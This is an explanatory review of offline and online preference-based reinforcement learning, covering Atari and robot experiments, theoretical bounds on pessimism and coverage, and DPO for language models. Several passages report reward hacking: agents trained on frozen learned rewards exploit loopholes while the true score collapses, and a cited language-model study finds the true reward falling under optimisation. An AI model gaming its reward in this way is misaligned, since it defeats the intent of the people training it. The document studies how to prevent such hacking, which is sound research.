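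Yang, Hsu and colleagues used existing human comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen and a robot arm pressing a button. Their method won clearly on one pen dataset (89.0 to 75.1), lost on the other (70.2 to 76.3), and roughly matched the best alternative on the button task (71.2 to 70.0). Its lead was much larger in experiments where a program made the comparisons, but those used different tasks and recordings.

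Luu and colleagues used human answers for one Hopper dataset because even many answers from a program had worked poorly there. With ten human answers, automatic labelling raised the score from 36.5 to 91.1. They also trained a real robot arm on 50 recordings per task, about half of them successful. A person answered five questions about lifting a banana and ten about opening a drawer.

| Training method | Banana lifted | Drawer opened |
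|---|---|---|
| Copying the recordings | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reward fitted to the person's answers | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Same, with automatic labels added | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With ten attempts per task, the two or three extra successes with automatic labels could easily be due to chance. In one failed attempt at the banana task, the reward fitted only to the person's five answers gave high scores to steps where the robot was failing, while the reward fitted with automatic labels gave them low scores.

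## When is fresh feedback needed after all?

A reward function can be fitted without an online loop, and offline methods have trained good policies from recorded trajectories and a small number of comparisons. Those methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Two video-game studies show what can happen when the comparisons are fixed but the agent can try any behaviour.

### Questions asked only at the start

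Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing one at a time. In one version, they collected every comparison at the beginning of training, and the agent kept training without new ones. A program made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game using the true score, so human mistakes did not affect the results.

In Pong, learning the reward function without fresh feedback sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to extremely long volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL [reinforcement learning] rather than provided statically".

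The early clips probably explain the result. Early in training, a Pong agent often misses the ball and rarely gets it past the opponent. Comparisons of these clips therefore contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. A reward function can predict nearly all of those comparisons correctly and still give the agent little reward for scoring.

The conclusion goes further than this experiment supports. The fixed answers all came from the start of training, when the agent played badly. A fixed set of games by players of mixed ability would include more winning points, and the experiment doesn't test a reward fitted to such a set.

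### Freezing a reward that had already worked

Ibarz and colleagues came closer to that test. They first trained agents on nine Atari games with an online loop, using up to 6,800 answers per game. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The answers used to train this reward model covered the first agent's play from its early attempts to its best games.

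The second agent didn't do significantly better in any game, despite the apparent advantage of a reward that no longer changed while it was learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted one training run for each of these three games, and in all three the learned reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward function.

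The first agent could have found loopholes too. But once an exploit became common in its play, the annotator would see clips of it, and the next version of the reward would score it lower. In some online runs, the game score fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the annotator's answers contained mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

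The final reward model included corrections for exploits that the first agent had tried. The second agent learned by a different path, so it could reach exploits the first had never tried. Comparisons that cover good play may miss some kinds of bad play that the reward model scores highly.

### How a good fit leads to a bad policy

Suppose a robot's recordings show it crossing a room at between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and people usually prefer the faster of two clips. Reward hacking could then develop as follows:

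1. The algorithm fits a reward of 2 points for each extra metre per second. This predicts the stored answers well, including those held out for checking.
2. Policy training makes the robot faster, because that raises the return. Up to 1.5 metres per second, people would agree with the change.
3. The robot goes faster than in any recording. No pair covers these speeds, so the reward there is an extrapolation. A linear reward continues along the same slope, while a neural network's output can depend heavily on its design and starting values.
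4. At 4 metres per second, the robot skids into the wall. The learned reward is still 5 points higher than at 1.5 metres per second.
5. With fixed answers, nothing lowers this estimate, so further training makes the robot faster still.

Optimisation also tends to pick whatever the reward function overestimates. Suppose one familiar route has a true return of 2, which the algorithm estimates exactly. Another 1,000 routes have a true return of 0, but their estimates have independent errors drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these 1,000 estimates will be about 3.2 on average, so the algorithm will almost certainly choose a worthless route, even though the errors average out to zero over all the routes.

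A fresh answer can break this process at the last step. The person sees the robot skidding in one clip and driving normally in the other, and prefers the second. The model had predicted the opposite, so the answer changes the reward a lot.

It helps to ask for fresh feedback early. Both Atari studies allowed for random mistakes in the answers, which weakens the effect of very surprising answers. The reward function therefore recovers much more slowly if the skidding clip's lead has grown from 3 points to 6.

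### Why a better fit would not have been enough

A reward function can fail because it predicts the stored answers badly, or because it predicts them well but is wrong elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues checked how well their reward models fitted the data by comparing each game's loss with the minimum set by ties. A tie has a loss of at least 0.69 however good the model is, so if 80% of the answers in a dataset are ties, the average loss can't be below about 0.55.

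In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to the minimum, yet agents trained on the frozen rewards did much worse. Enduro, a racing game, seemed to have the worst fit, with a loss more than four times the minimum, but its learned reward still tracked the game score closely and agents played well. Points in Enduro build up continuously, so the program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned to give crashes low reward.

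Hero was in between, with a loss 50% to 100% above the minimum. Across these games, the loss on stored pairs poorly predicted which frozen rewards an agent could exploit.

Errors in timing may matter more. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents can exploit a learned reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. Suppose a game gives 100 points for picking up a key, and the reward model assigns some of that reward to the steps just before the pickup. If the agent then takes the key, the error makes little difference to the total. But the agent could also walk up to the key and back repeatedly, collecting reward each time without taking the key.

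The size of a reward is also hard to learn. If the judge never makes mistakes, 11 points against 10 gets the same label as 100 against 10. The reward model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only if the data happen to include comparisons with rewards in between. Otherwise, an agent trained on that model may spend its time on something worth 11 points and neglect something worth 100.

A larger network or more passes through the data can reduce fitting error but can't reliably close a loophole in the learned reward, because many reward functions fit the stored comparisons equally well and some of them reward the exploit. Preventing the exploit requires a comparison that includes it, outside knowledge, or a policy that stays away from unfamiliar behaviour.

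### Staying close to the recordings

Offline policy training takes the last of these routes. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, copies only recorded actions, so it can't copy driving at 4 metres per second if no recording shows the robot choosing that speed, however high the fitted reward. In both Atari experiments, by contrast, the agents acted freely in the game, so their failures don't contradict the successes of offline methods.

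Staying close to the recordings gives this protection, but it also prevents an offline method from learning whether 2 metres per second would be safe and better. It protects only against behaviour missing from the recordings. People usually compare a small part of the recorded data, so the fitted reward can still be wrong about recorded steps that nobody judged.

### The case for pessimism

For linear rewards, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved shows where the problem lies. Let w* be the person's true weights and ŵ the fitted weights. For d features and n answers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

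√(average of ((ŵ − w*)·Δ)²) ≤ K√((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The average is over the stored pairs, and K is a constant that depends on the problem. The left side is the typical error in the predicted return difference for pairs like those in the dataset.

This bound applies to the pairs that people compared, but a policy may choose something else. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for every n greater than 1, the policy with the highest fitted reward can fall short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, so collecting more answers in the same way doesn't necessarily help.

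Suppose a robot can take route A, B or C, and the model learns a separate score for each. A is truly the best, and C is truly 1 point worse than A. Of the n answers, all but one compare A with B, and the last compares A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best fit puts C's score as far above A's as the limit on the weights allows, and the robot takes route C. The average loss is therefore about 0.27 points, however large n is.

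With only one comparison, C's score could plausibly be far below A's. A pessimistic algorithm, which judges each route by its lowest plausible return, therefore chooses A.

The same calculation works with features. Suppose there are two, progress in metres and time near an obstacle in seconds, and their differences are uncorrelated across the stored pairs. Let x be a route's feature vector minus that of a familiar reference route. The lowest plausible return relative to the reference is then

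ŵ·x − ε√(x₁²/s₁² + x₂²/s₂²).

Here ε is the bound on the typical error, and s₁ and s₂ are the typical sizes of the two feature differences in the dataset (the square roots of their average squares). A feature that hardly differs within pairs has a small s, so relying on it risks a larger error.

In the table below, ε is 0.2, s₁ is 2 metres and s₂ is only 0.1 seconds. The fitted weights are (1, 0.8), so the reward wrongly favours time near the obstacle. Few answers test the second weight, and any value from −1.2 to 2.8 is plausible.

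| Route | x | Fitted return | Allowance for error | Lowest plausible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the obstacle | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Past the obstacle | (3, 2) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

The fitted reward favours the route past the obstacle, while the pessimistic score favours the clear route.

Zhu and colleagues proved that, if the data cover the best policy well enough, a pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). They extended this guarantee to comparisons of whole trajectories. They suggest that developers can get a similar effect in practice by penalising changes to the policy, as InstructGPT's developers did, or by using an existing offline algorithm such as conservative Q-learning. Like the error bound, these guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in known features.

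### What coverage costs

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) measures coverage with a single number, C. At each step, the best policy has some probability of being in a given state and taking a given action, and so does the policy that made the recordings. C is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second over all steps, states and actions. For example, if the best policy turns left beside the vase at step 8 in 60% of its runs and the recorded policy does so in 6%, C is at least 10. If the recorded policy never does so, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

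Suppose each trajectory has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and each of the n recorded trajectories comes with one noisy score for its return. Ren and Xie prove that their algorithm's policy falls short of the best policy by at most about

H²√(C/n).

The following figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their proportions mean anything.

| Steps H | Coverage number C | Trajectories n | H²√(C/n) | Highest possible return |
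|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 160,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 | 640,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 16 | 160,000 | 4 | 20 |
| 40 | 4 | 160,000 | 8 | 40 |

Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. If C quadruples, keeping the error the same also takes four times as many. If the number of steps doubles, it takes sixteen times as many trajectories to keep the same error in points, or four times as many to keep the error at the same share of the highest possible return.

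The robot doesn't act while the algorithm runs. The algorithm looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the scores and recorded steps but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still look good, and repeats.

C depends only on the best policy, so the recordings don't have to include every kind of bad behaviour. A pessimistic algorithm can avoid the skid at 4 metres per second even if no recording shows it. The Atari agents were trained on frozen rewards with no allowance for uncertainty, so they could end up exploiting a loophole because nobody had judged it.

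Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H²/√n rate when each trajectory has only one score, even if actions have predictable results and C is at most 2. This setting requires H times as many trajectories as having a reward label at every step. The requirement is much larger if the goal isn't a sum of per-step rewards. If a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, any offline method may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps.

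Comparisons contain less information than scores. Ren and Xie extend their guarantee to pairs of trajectories and describe the result as the same up to constants that depend on the preference model. But these constants also depend on the number of steps, H. With a judge whose consistency β is 1, their formula multiplies the main error term by about 17 for 5 steps, 210 for 10 steps and 31,000 for 20 steps. For 5 steps, the same guarantee therefore requires about 300 times as many pairs.

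The factor grows so quickly because returns can differ by as much as H. A judge with β = 1 almost never chooses the lower of two returns that differ by 20, so the answer gives almost no information about the size of the difference. With β = 0.05, the judge makes more mistakes and the factor for 20 steps is only about 64. This is a worst-case calculation, and a dataset of trajectories with similar returns may need far fewer answers. Still, the guarantee for comparisons is much weaker than H²√(C/n) alone would imply.

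### The case for going online

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, argue that systematic online learning is essential. Stored comparisons may be biased, may cover the wrong behaviour, or may come from a rater of limited competence. Their algorithm starts with the stored data and then collects more:

1. It uses the stored trajectories and answers to estimate which reward weights are plausible and how the environment responds to actions.
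2. It draws two plausible combinations of reward and environment, and calculates the best policy for each.
3. It runs each policy once and asks the rater which trajectory is better.
4. It updates its estimates and repeats from step 2.

Both policies are candidates for the best policy, so the queries concentrate on behaviour that the final policy might use. If a loophole scores well under some plausible reward function, the algorithm is likely to try it and request feedback on it.

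Agnihotri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed set of stored comparisons, the upper bound on the final policy's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of online rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly halve the bound. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the number of stored comparisons grows and as the rater approaches an expert. With enough good stored comparisons, online rounds can improve little. The theorem therefore supports collecting fresh feedback when the stored data are poor, but doesn't show that it is always essential.

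In two simulated environments, the online algorithm did better than two methods that train only on stored comparisons. This is evidence that going online helps, although the online algorithm also had trajectories and answers that the other methods never received. The raters were programs, and the researchers varied how consistent these programs were and how much they knew about the true reward. Both factors substantially affected the results.

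Fresh questions don't remove every kind of bias. In the practical version of the algorithm, the same rater gives both the stored and the new answers, using the same imperfect idea of the reward. New trajectories can fill gaps in coverage, but a rater who wrongly thinks speed matters more than safety will repeat that mistake in the new answers.

Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar with real people inside an online loop. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. More comparisons judged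 by the same standards wouldn't necessarily have fixed these problems.

Online feedback doesn't have to be immediate. In the experiments with human annotators, people labelled new clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in between. The planned rate of questions also fell during training. Of the 6,300 answers due after the initial 500, nearly half were due in the first 10 million of 50 million steps.

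A team with a fixed dataset could do a slower version of this by training a policy, having people compare its clips with the old recordings, adding the answers to the dataset and fitting the reward again. Even one round would test the behaviour the policy actually chose. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves say that choosing questions one at a time during training is infeasible in practice for language models, because developers usually collect preferences in batches.

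Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect fresh feedback but limit exploration. Their method, BRIDGE, starts with expert demonstrations instead of stored comparisons. It learns to imitate the expert and identifies the policies close enough to the demonstrations to be plausible. It then runs pairs of these policies and asks a person which resulting trajectory is better.

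They measure regret, which here means the total return lost during the online rounds compared with always using the best policy. For n demonstrations and T rounds, their upper bound is roughly

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ),

where γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state and action. Leaving out constants, with 100 rounds and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 11.5 for 100 demonstrations and 1.3 for 10,000. More demonstrations shrink the set of plausible policies, which leaves less to learn from comparisons.

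In simulated tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone. The theory assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to a collection of mediocre recordings. With enough demonstrations from the best policy, imitation alone would be sufficient.

### Fixed and fresh answers for language models

For language models, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the trajectory. "Online" training can mean that the current model writes new responses, that somebody judges new responses, or both. Developers usually finish the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, then use it to score new responses without collecting new human judgments.

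This recipe can fail in the same way as the frozen Atari rewards. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of language models in which the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the learned reward.

A more thoroughly offline method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, one of the two methods that Agnihotri and colleagues used for comparison. It trains the language model on stored pairs without fitting a separate reward model or generating new responses. The reward is implicit in the language model's own probabilities:

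reward of a response = b × log(probability now / probability before training),

where b is a positive constant. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and takes gradient steps on the usual loss.

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.02, and b is 1. After training, the preferred response has a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.001. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the other, so the predicted probability of the person's answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.91 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10. But the preferred response is only half as likely as before. The two responses have lost a total probability of 0.029 to other responses, which people may never have compared.

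Lambert calls this *preference displacement* and suggests it may be one reason online methods can do better, although its practical effect is not well understood. Another possible reason is that the stored responses often come from other models or earlier versions of the same model, so they may not resemble what the current model writes. Some newer DPO variants address this by generating new responses during training and getting a preference signal for them, sometimes from a reward model.

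According to Lambert, several studies, including some that controlled for the training data, have found that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO. Developers of leading models still use DPO and similar methods extensively because they are simple and make it quick to try out changes. The choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm. The studies comparing reinforcement learning with DPO mostly concern fresh responses and don't measure the value of fresh human answers.

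Developers also disagree about whether stored responses need to come from the model being trained. Work on Tülu 3, a set of language models from November 2024, indicated that some should. The argument is the same as for robots, that the comparisons should cover the kind of output the model produces. Tülu 3's preference data therefore mixed the model's own responses with those of many other models.

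Two 2025 projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, followed a different theory, Delta Learning, according to which the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. Both teams independently chose to take the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from a version with about one-fiftieth as many parameters.

Lambert recommends that most developers start with DPO-like methods and stored preferences, usually from a strong AI model. AI judges have biases, such as favoring longer answers and text that resembles their own output. Having the same model judge fresh responses wouldn't remove those biases.
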